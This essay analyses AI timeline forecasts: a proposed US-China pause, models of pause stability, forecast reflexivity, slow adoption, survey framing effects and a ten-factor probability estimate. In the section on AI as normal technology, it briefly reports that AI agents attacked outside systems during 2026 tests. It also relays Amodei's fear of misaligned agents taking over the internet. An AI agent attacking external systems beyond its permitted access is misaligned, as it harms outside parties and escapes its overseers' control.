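In the main scenario of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is about as good as top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited centres. Companies also publish their research, and Kokotajlo would have them disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

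Plan A would delay AI that matches top human experts much less than it would delay more capable AI. AI would match top human experts in about 2035, only five years after Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone. Many people would call such AI transformative, and companies would be free to use it during a five-year pause at that level.

Axios lists obstacles to Plan A, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. The project recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen, so the plan's 2040 date is not a forecast.

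ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own AI companies and keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to learn from, so they would slow down too. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and therefore wants a deal with China. These views are compatible, because the American lead may not last through a slowdown as long as the one Lifland wants, even if it would survive a modest one.

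### Why a pause may not last

Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a pause between two rivals could hold. A follower starts six months behind the leader and advances according to

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term represents learning from the leader, and δ is about 0.11 per month. At first, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

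Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The later a country cheats, the more computing power it has, and the less time the other country has to respond. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, until one of the countries loses more from the monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

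In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. It happens after 25.5 months if both countries do matched, verified safety research during the pause, and after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much as in the main example. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

The inputs are assumptions. Gan takes several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, and a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Gan also assumes how much each government values cooperation. The results are sensitive to these assumptions. For example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a pause would last longer if the agreement also limited chip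 production.

Growing compute also makes a pause less effective at delaying AI. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so at any given level of capability it doubles every 12 months. If all capability research stops for the first *P* months, the time *T* until AI surpasses human scientists satisfies

2^(T/12) = 2^(P/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1.

Without a pause, *T* is 18 months. With a 12-month pause it is about 23, a delay of only five months, because companies restart with four times the compute and do 18 months' worth of research in 11. If the pause began in month 15 instead, the delay would be between ten and eleven months, because only three months' worth of research would be left to speed up.

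This calculation assumes that investors keep buying chips throughout a year in which companies are not allowed to build better models to run on them. Investors might well stop, and a long pause could then lead to a shortage of money. The permission and supply conditions would fail together, and the delay would be longer than the formula implies.

### How forecasts change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect called *reflexivity*. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity among the limitations of AI forecasting, under the heading "Forecasts Shape What They Predict", and observe that models of AI progress increasingly affect expectations and investment.

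Forecasts can slow AI down by alarming people. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Employees signed the July statement because leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei also argues partly from forecasts. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. If he had thought that was thirty years away, he would have had much less reason to delay a training run in November.

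The same forecasts can also speed AI up. A lender who expects TAI in 2029 has a reason to fund data centres now that a lender who expects it in 2060 lacks. Moore's law may have sped up chip development in the same way. Governments that believe TAI is close may also try harder to build it first. Amodei says that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead help it raise the industry's safety standards, but he admits that they also accelerate the field.

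Anthropic's shareholders may have reacted in this second way. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a company that says its models may soon be able to build their successors gives investors a reason to buy as well as to worry.

Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability *q* that TAI will arrive by 2030. If alarm is the only response, the true probability might be 1 − *q*, since people would pause development after a high forecast and become complacent after a low one. The only forecast that matches the true probability is then 50%. If racing is the only response, the true probability might be 0.2 + 0.6*q*, and 50% is again the only forecast that matches it.

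Now suppose the forecaster mistakenly says 60%. If the forecast causes alarm, the true probability falls to 40%, so the forecast is 20 points too high. If it causes racing, the true probability rises to 56%, and the forecast looks nearly right. These figures are invented, but an optimistic forecast made during an investment boom may come true partly because people believed it, which makes its success weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

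### Was the forecast wrong?

A government ban would not prove the AI Futures Project's conditional dates wrong, because those dates assume that nobody intervenes. Similarly, a doctor who predicts a heart attack unless her patient stops smoking isn't wrong if he quits because of her warning and stays healthy. A Metaculus user who gave the same date without that condition should have allowed for the possibility of a ban.

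For decision-makers, Sarma and colleagues recommend questions about how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. A forecaster can give an official one date that assumes a slowdown and another that assumes none, and these dates can be useful even if they lead her to choose the slowdown.

A pause can excuse a missed forecast only up to the length of the delay it caused. If no automated coder exists in 2030, a forecaster who expected one in 2028 can't blame the pauses of 2026, which the AI Futures Project estimates caused delays of days or weeks. Predictions about the years before a pause can still be checked. But if development stopped for five years, nobody would find out when transformative AI would have arrived without the pause, and forecasts of that date could be judged only by their accuracy up to the pause.

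## Why transformation asks more of society than capability does

Suppose no company pauses, no government intervenes, and in 2030 a developer finishes an AI system that can do any job a person can do at a computer. A forecast of this capability for 2030 would already be correct, but a forecast of a transformed economy would still depend on hospitals, banks and courts adopting the system. Their managers had no part in building it and may not want it.

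### Which conditions each stage needs

Sarma and colleagues divide the path to transformative AI into three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when that ability becomes part of widely used products or ordinary work. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

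The third stage begins well short of TAI. An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would be measurable, but nobody would compare it to the industrial revolution.

| Condition | Capability existence | Operational deployment | Societal transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | At least one leading country can keep working | Customers' countries stay orderly too | Order lasts as long as firms and public bodies take to reorganise |
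| Supply | Chips, power and researchers for training and experiments | Chips and power to run the system for millions of users | The same, plus what users need, such as retrained staff or robots |
| Permission | Developers may train models and use them internally | Developers may sell them | Regulators, courts and professions let AI do the work, field by field |
| Adoption | Needed only for the revenue it brings in | Needed by definition | Needed in depth, because users have to change how they work |
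| General social progress | Not needed over a few years | Helps, because users need skills | Helps more, especially through education and competent government |

The permission condition changes most between stages. A developer needs one government's permission to train a model. It needs much more to put an AI doctor to work: a medical regulator must license the system, insurers must cover it and hospitals must accept the liability, and all of this must happen again in each new country. General social progress isn't strictly necessary even for the last stage, since an army or an authoritarian state can order its staff to use AI.

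### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow transformation in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and don't consider it trivial.

1. AI has its effects when people use it, not when developers build it.
2. Several steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, and people, firms and regulators limit the speed of each step.
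3. Many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so a more capable system doesn't remove them.
4. Transformation will therefore take decades, even if capabilities advance quickly.

Narayanan describes four steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model, though they tend to crowd into the same ideas. Second, companies turn the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in, but a capable model may be too unreliable to sell. Third, individuals start to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps, which takes time to learn. Fourth, organisations, laws and norms adapt, and a firm may have to reorganise before it gains much.

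Electricity is the main precedent. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else where it was. They gained much more once they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

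Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will keep growing for decades, and doubts that the growth is due to any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

The first premise has become harder to accept since 2025. In 2026, AI agents that no customer had yet adopted attacked outside systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet already counts as using it. But this kind of use doesn't require institutions to change first, so the premise is weaker for harms than for economic benefits.

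In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That description fits the first two premises. But a process with many steps can still be quick if each step is short, so the estimate that transformation will take decades needs further support. Most of that support comes from the history of earlier technologies.

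Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back capability. He says AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing this view with *AI 2027*, treats the point as a basic difference between them. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from real use. If they are right, even a forecast of capability alone has to assume adoption. They seem more likely to be right about surgery than about programming, because a laboratory can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers automatically, but it can't do that with patients.

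### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that a sufficiently capable AI system could reorganise its workplace by learning on the job, adapting to each organisation and solving its own deployment problems. A company might then take on an AI worker as easily as it hires a remote contractor. Companies that did so would put pressure on their competitors, and new firms built around AI could take customers from old firms that refused to change.

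One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples partly supports this argument. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, because the better product removed the need for users to learn anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most stubborn barriers lie outside the technology. An AI system that improves its own design still can't grant itself a licence to practise medicine. American air traffic control relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous and well known. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI is good at, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints.

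Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this process central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it in their essay because they think outside bottlenecks would still apply.

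*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that diffusion is slow, especially where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to understate AI's impact. AI can spread slowly and still have a large impact if a few users are enough to produce it.

### What a few users could change

AI research is the clearest case, because a company that automates its own research is both developer and customer and needs no hospital or bank to adopt anything. As Sarma and colleagues note, capabilities could therefore accelerate inside laboratories while the wider economy changes slowly. Slow adoption elsewhere can delay the automation of AI research mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

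Military power is a similar but less clear case. One government could gain a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare with AI that almost nobody else uses. To gain one with new aircraft or missiles, it would also need factories to build them and soldiers who know how to use them. Either advantage could meet Sarma and colleagues' definition of societal transformation, which includes effects on national security, without any change in how most people work.

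Economic growth is harder. Suppose that half of all working hours go into tasks that a remote worker could do, and that every product needs remote and on-site work in fixed proportions. AI then does all the remote work at negligible cost. If everyone who used to do that work moves to on-site jobs, there are twice as many people doing the work that now limits output, so output doubles:

1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

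If no office workers move into on-site work, output doesn't rise, because on-site work still limits it. The economy therefore grows only as fast as former office workers can retrain and find new jobs, which depends on schools, employers and housing as well as on AI.

Even the full doubling would not sustain the growth that some definitions of TAI require. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would raise that to 30%, and output would double in about two years and eight months. Growth could continue at that pace only if AI also took over on-site work.

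The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict. Firms can redesign products to need less on-site work, and AI that does research might invent cheap robots to do that work. Only a few people would need to use AI to invent the robots, but somebody would then have to build them, find sites for them and get permission to run them. So AI that can do research could bring TAI forward a great deal, but the date would still depend on the rest of society.

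### Adoption and productivity in 2026

People often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months as evidence that AI spreads unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this counts people who tried a free app out of curiosity, and that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They distinguish *deployment*, which gives people access to a capability, from *diffusion*, which depends on how much they use it and for what. For example, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

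In the US Census Bureau's broader survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in answers to the same question, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in four years and eight months. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will take about three years and four months. Both estimates are rough, since a rounding error of half a point in either percentage would change them considerably.

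The Census figure is a share of firms, so a small shop counts as much as a national chain, and a firm that uses AI for an occasional email counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it. In older estimates that Narayanan cites, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of these ranges imply that AI raised productivity by 25% during the hours it was used. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would bring a one-time gain of 25%, which is very large by ordinary standards but far smaller than that of the industrial revolution. Newer systems presumably achieve more per hour.

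Large companies are using AI more, but the share of firms that see an effect on their profits has not yet risen. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits before interest and tax was flat at 37%. This suggests that few additional firms had started to benefit, but it does not measure the size of the gains. A firm whose gain grew from 1% of profits to 10% would count the same in both years.

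The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan summarises their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple model shows how both figures could be true. Let *c* be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, then

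1 / (1 − c + c/2.8) = 1.3,

which gives a *c* of about 0.36. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The model treats all the extra activity as useful, which it may not be, and it uses the highest of the estimates. AI could also learn to do the testing and approving. But the downloads point to a limit that faster development can't remove, since somebody has to want the extra software.

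Earlier studies also found gaps between using AI and benefiting from it. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Research in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Both results are too old to show what current systems can do.

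Small effects now don't rule out large ones later. Firms may first have to spend years on training and reorganisation, and measured productivity can stay flat or even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Early data on electricity would have looked disappointing too. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the idea that adoption follows capability almost immediately, but it doesn't show whether the delay will be five years or thirty.

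### The 69-year gap in the survey

The 2023 survey of AI researchers seems to offer a direct estimate of that delay. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but did not give the same chance of *full automation of labor* until 2116. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". On this reading, the experts expect society to take 69 years to deploy the technology fully.

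The wording of the question rules this reading out. Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The question about occupations and the one about HLMI both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues themselves list the gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when much the same thing is described in different words.

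Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But the question about occupations left out the clause about undisrupted science. Before answering it, respondents also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that machines would take over last. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have allowed for adoption despite the instruction, so beliefs about adoption could explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much.

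The 2022 survey also counts against reading the gap as an adoption delay. Its dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. If the gap measured the time society needs to adopt AI, that time would have fallen by 35 years between one survey and the next.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar gap in its 2016 survey, with even odds of HLMI in 45 years and of full automation in 122. Respondents also estimated when machines could replace AI researchers. Those who had studied in Asia put this 109 years away, while others from the same region put HLMI, which includes every task an AI researcher does, only 30 years away. AI laboratories are very unlikely to need 79 years to adopt an automated AI researcher. Since the gap appears even for a single job in the respondents' own field, the question's focus on occupations probably explains more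 of it than slow adoption by society does.

To measure the expected delay between capability and adoption, researchers would have to ask the same people for both dates and define the adoption date explicitly, for example as the year when machines do half of all paid work.

### Which timelines need working institutions

A forecast's name doesn't reliably show whether it includes adoption. Cotra's model, for example, forecasts transformative AI but has no term for the years a trained model would take to transform the economy.

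| Forecast | What has to happen | Who has to use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI in the expert surveys | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody |
| Full automation of labor in the same surveys | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody |
| Cotra's date for TAI | Somebody can afford to train a transformative model | Nobody, in the model |
| The AI Futures Project's automated coder | A leading AI company values AI coding above its human programmers | That company |
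| AI as a "technology of the century" by 2040 | AI's effects on society match those of the century's leading technology | Firms, public bodies and consumers |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | AI raises output across much of the economy | Most industries, or new firms that replace them |

The superforecasters gave TAI by 2070 a much lower probability than Cotra's model produced from their inputs. Adoption may be one reason, because their question was about actual economic growth.

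For the last two forecasts in the table, the adoption delay can matter more than when the technology arrives. If one forecaster expects the capability in 2030, another expects it in 2047, and both allow five years for adoption, they expect transformation in 2035 and 2052, 17 years apart. If the first forecaster instead allows 30 years, as the history of electricity might suggest, her date for transformation moves by 25 years, from 2035 to 2060.

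Institutions that work well won't always shorten the delay. Narayanan warns governments against both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy. A medical regulator that spends three years testing an AI surgeon before approving it has done its job, and a forecaster has to include those three years. Approving it untested may save time at first, but a series of deaths could lead hospitals to stop using AI surgeons.

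## How much the risk of disruption changes a forecast

Anyone with a forecast that assumes no disruption can convert it into an all-things-considered one, using the rule that gave the homeowner her 66% chance of a finished kitchen. For a milestone by year T,

P(by T) = P(no disruption) × P(by T, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(by T, given disruption).

Suppose that in any given year there is a 4% chance of a war, crash or ban serious enough to disrupt AI development, and that the forecast looks six years ahead. The chance of six years without a disruption is 0.96⁶, or about 78%. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in time without a disruption and a 20% chance with one, then

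0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 0.43.

With these illustrative inputs, the forecast falls from 50% to 43%. The reduction equals the chance of a disruption (22%) times the amount a disruption would lower the forecast (30 percentage points), so a disruption has to be both fairly likely and quite damaging to change a short-term forecast much.

### Disruptions that come too late

A war in 2031 can't delay an AI system that a company finished in 2029. So in some of the futures that contain a disruption, the milestone comes first.

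Suppose the 50% is spread evenly over the six years, so that the milestone has a one in twelve chance of arriving in each. The milestone then arrives in an earlier year than the disruption in about a fifth of the futures with a disruption. These cases account for all of the 20% in the example, so that figure implies, rather pessimistically, that a disruption that comes first always pushes the milestone past the deadline. Even if such a disruption ruled out the milestone for good, the median would move only from six years away to about seven, provided the chance without a disruption kept rising at the same pace.

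At the same yearly risk of 4%, only about 20% of futures stay free of disruption for 40 years. A forecast over that period therefore depends mostly on how well AI development recovers from disruption. There would be 1.6 disruptions on average, and if each set progress back five years, the average delay would be eight years. A delay of that length would still leave a milestone expected in year 10 well within the 40 years, but it would push one expected in year 38 beyond them.

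### Ten factors and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the risks of disruption one by one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%.

Their milestone requires AI to be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, and to be in use on a large scale before 2043. An AI system as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count. They split the path to this milestone into ten factors and estimated the probability of each, assuming success on the ones before it.

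| Factor | Probability by 2043 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Technical |
| Researchers find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Technical |
| The cost of running the AI falls below $25 an hour | 16% | Technical |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | Technical |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Technical |
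| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Social |
| AI systems do not themselves cause a delay | 90% | Social |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Social |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Social |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | Social |

A *derailment* here is an event outside the technology that pushes the milestone past the forecast date. A disruption that delays the milestone by two years isn't a derailment if the milestone would otherwise have arrived three years before that date.

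The five social factors multiply to about 38% and the five technical ones to about 1.1%. Without any risk from war, disease, depression or regulation, the estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the technical factors are the main reason it is low. Going from 100% to 0.4% takes about eight halvings, and the social factors account for fewer than one and a half of them.

The factor for chips and power could count as either technical or social, because it depends partly on whether investors and local officials cooperate. If it counts as social, the social factors multiply to 17% and the technical ones to 2.3%, so the technical factors still lower the forecast more. The milestone requires large-scale use, but no factor accounts for customers who could use such AI and choose not to.

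### Where the social percentages come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are not experts on war, so they collected other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. That becomes 36% over fifteen years if the yearly risk stays constant. Metaculus users put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2035 at 40%.

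Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but settled on 40% for any severe war by 2042 because a country that sees a rival about to achieve AGI has more reason to attack. They guessed that three in four such wars would delay the milestone past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. The five years covered by the superforecasters' estimates ended in July 2026 without such a conflict. This is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high, since events with a 14% chance usually don't happen.

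Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count COVID-19 as a mild pandemic. For severe ones, they start from research that implies a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic like the 1918 flu, or 18% by 2043. Many such pandemics would not derail AGI, because vaccines might arrive quickly or the delay might be short. They estimate a 5% chance that a natural pandemic derails AGI and another 5% chance that an engineered one does.

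They count one depression in about 200 years that slowed technology, which implies a 10% chance of another in the next 20 years. They assume half of such depressions would cause a derailment. As evidence that the Great Depression slowed technology, they cite American applications for utility patents, which fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. This suggests more lasting damage than is visible on Kurzweil's chart, although firms short of cash may cut patent filings by a larger proportion than they cut invention.

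Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess at the other two social factors. They list technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power and human cloning, and guess there is a 30% chance that humans will stall AGI. They also guess there is a 10% chance that early AGI systems will cause a delay, perhaps by warning people that further development is too dangerous.

Spread evenly over 20 years, all five risks come to just under a 5% chance of derailment per year, and war, pandemic and depression alone come to about 2.5%. The 4% in the first example is therefore not far from these two forecasters' estimates, though it covered every serious disruption, including those that would not cause a missed deadline.

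The risks also depend on when the milestone would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower the risk estimates substantially. At the yearly rate above, the chance of avoiding derailment is 78% over five years and 61% over ten, compared with 38% over twenty. Even these figures would understate the chance of AGI by 2043, because a system due in 2030 could be ten years late and still meet the deadline.

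They also used their method to estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2100, and got 41%. The probabilities for the social factors multiply to 72% in that estimate, far higher than for 2043. The longer period will probably contain more wars and depressions, but AI development would have decades to recover from most of them. A forecast that considered only the chance of avoiding every disruption would have given the social factors a lower probability for 2100 than for 2043.

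### Technical estimates that now look too low

The lowest of the ten probabilities, 16%, is for the cost of running the AI. It rests on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least ten thousand times what Cotra allowed for a transformative model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that the computation AGI needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, above or below.

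An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, so on their estimate it could run between 1.5 and 15 brains. In practice, it could run many thousands of AI agents at once, each doing skilled programming. The computing power needed for programming is therefore near the bottom of their range or below it. An AI system that could do every job might need much more.

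The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar objection in a 2023 online debate about the estimate. He argued that, by its logic, matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Ted Sanders replied that he did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely. He added that arguments about the brain could persuade him to lower the compute requirement by a factor of 10 or 100, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points.

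Later events have also cast doubt on the estimate for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for a speculative project. Anthropic has since raised more than $100 billion in a single share offering. They also described 50% yearly growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue as "blistering". At that growth rate, their figure for 2042 implies revenue of about $40 billion in 2025. By the end of that year, the world was spending more than that every quarter on AI chips from Nvidia and its rivals. Their most demanding scenarios, with a billion silicon wafers and 10,000 large power plants, are still remote.

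Evidence on fast learning is mixed. Many human skills take years of practice in which each attempt depends on the last, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that AI would find a way around this by 2043. Christiano pointed out that developers can train tens of thousands of copies in parallel. Sanders answered that this helps less when each attempt happens in the real world, as with self-driving cars, and that he struggled to imagine how an AI system would practise teaching children to swim. Progress in programming has since supported Christiano's view, but it is weak evidence about skills that must be practised in the real world.

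The growth in time horizons makes 60% for algorithms look cautious, though the tasks are mostly software. It provides almost no evidence about robots. Sanders argued that many people would operate robots remotely for very low wages, yet companies rarely employ them to do it, which suggests that robot bodies are not good enough even when a human controls them.

Suppose a forecaster who accepts the more recent evidence raises the estimates for algorithms to 90%, fast learning and running costs to 80% each, and chips and power to 90%, but leaves robots at 60%. With these illustrative numbers, the product of the technical estimates rises from 1.1% to 31%, and the original social factors reduce it to 12%. Social risk now lowers the forecast by 19 percentage points instead of less than one. Optimists about the technology therefore have more reason to examine their social assumptions, unless they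 expect AGI so soon that few disruptions could come first.

### Is it fair to multiply ten probabilities?

"Multiple-stage fallacy" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying until the event looks nearly impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection. They admit that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer, and they discuss a famous failure.

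In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump's chances had instead risen with each stage, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have been 14%.

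Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes success at the earlier stages and there is no other route to the outcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they met both requirements. They kept the steps general so that any plausible kind of AGI would have to pass through them. They also say they would have given chip production a much lower figure than 46% in a world not heading towards AGI. The 41% estimate for 2100 shows that the method can produce high estimates, but not that the estimates for 2043 are right.

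The AI researcher Richard Ngo made three more specific objections. First, Taiwan would matter much less if chip production had expanded massively. Second, heavy regulation would slow research on algorithms and hardware, so if that research has succeeded, heavy regulation probably didn't happen. Third, if the five technical steps are so hard that they could only just be finished by 2043, there would be hardly any time left afterwards for a war or pandemic to interfere.

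Sanders replied that the derailments come before AGI and not after it. He restated the calculation as

P(AGI by 2043) = P(AGI if nothing derails it) × P(no derailment, given that AGI is otherwise on track).

This answers the third objection and much of the second. The technical factors now describe what would happen without a derailment, so their success is not evidence that governments chose not to regulate. But this works only if each figure follows that definition, and Ngo noted that the discussion of derailments often assumes AGI already exists.

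A forecaster who mixes the two approaches can count the same risk twice. The 43% in the first example already allows for disruption. If a forecaster mistook it for a forecast that assumes no disruption and multiplied it by the 78% chance of avoiding disruption, the result would be 34%, with much of the risk subtracted twice. The same mistake can happen with the technical factors. If the 60% for algorithms reflects all the ways research projects go wrong in practice, it may already account for funding crises or government interference, which also appear further down the list.

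Sanders called the point about Taiwan "a great criticism" and accepted that the war estimate might be too high because it relied too much on where factories are now. But so far, chip output has multiplied while most of the leading factories have stayed in Taiwan, so growth alone doesn't spread production out. Even halving the risk of derailment by war, from 30% to 15%, would raise the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.49%.

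Erich Grunewald, another participant in the debate, thought a financial crisis was less likely to derail AI than the estimate assumed, with perhaps a 10% chance instead of 50%. His figure would raise the factor for depressions from 95% to 99%. He could see no sign of past crises in data on the size of AI models or the compute used to train them. But those crises came before companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so they are weak evidence of how the next one would affect it.

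### Risks that come together

When two requirements are correlated, multiplying their probabilities can understate the chance of meeting both. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 51% chance that manufacturers would make enough chips and a 57% chance that there would be enough electricity. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 29%. But if AGI needs few chips, it also needs few power plants, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven equally likely levels of need and estimated the chance of meeting both requirements at each. The average was 46%.

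The same reasoning may apply between factors. AI that is cheap to run probably needs fewer chips, so the 46% should be higher in futures where the cost target is met. If cheap running costs ruled out the three most demanding levels, the average of the other four would be 79%. That is probably too generous, because training requirements could still be very large, but the result is sensitive to this assumption.

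Correlation among social risks can have a similar effect. Suppose a derailing war causes the depression in 4 percentage points of the 5% risk of a derailing depression. The factor for avoiding war already excludes those futures. In the 70% of futures without such a war, the remaining depression risk is 1/70, or 1.4%, so the factor for avoiding depression should be 98.6% instead of 95%. The chance of avoiding both rises from 66.5% to 69%.

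For all five social factors, the individual risks allow a wide range of totals.

| How the five derailments relate | Chance of avoiding all five | Final estimate, with the original technical factors |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same future | 15% | 0.16% |
| Independent | 38% | 0.40% |
| The smaller risks occur only in futures that also contain the largest | 70% | 0.74% |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and said he had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur. But the 1918 flu spread during the First World War, and war can also cause a depression or lead governments to take control of AI companies.

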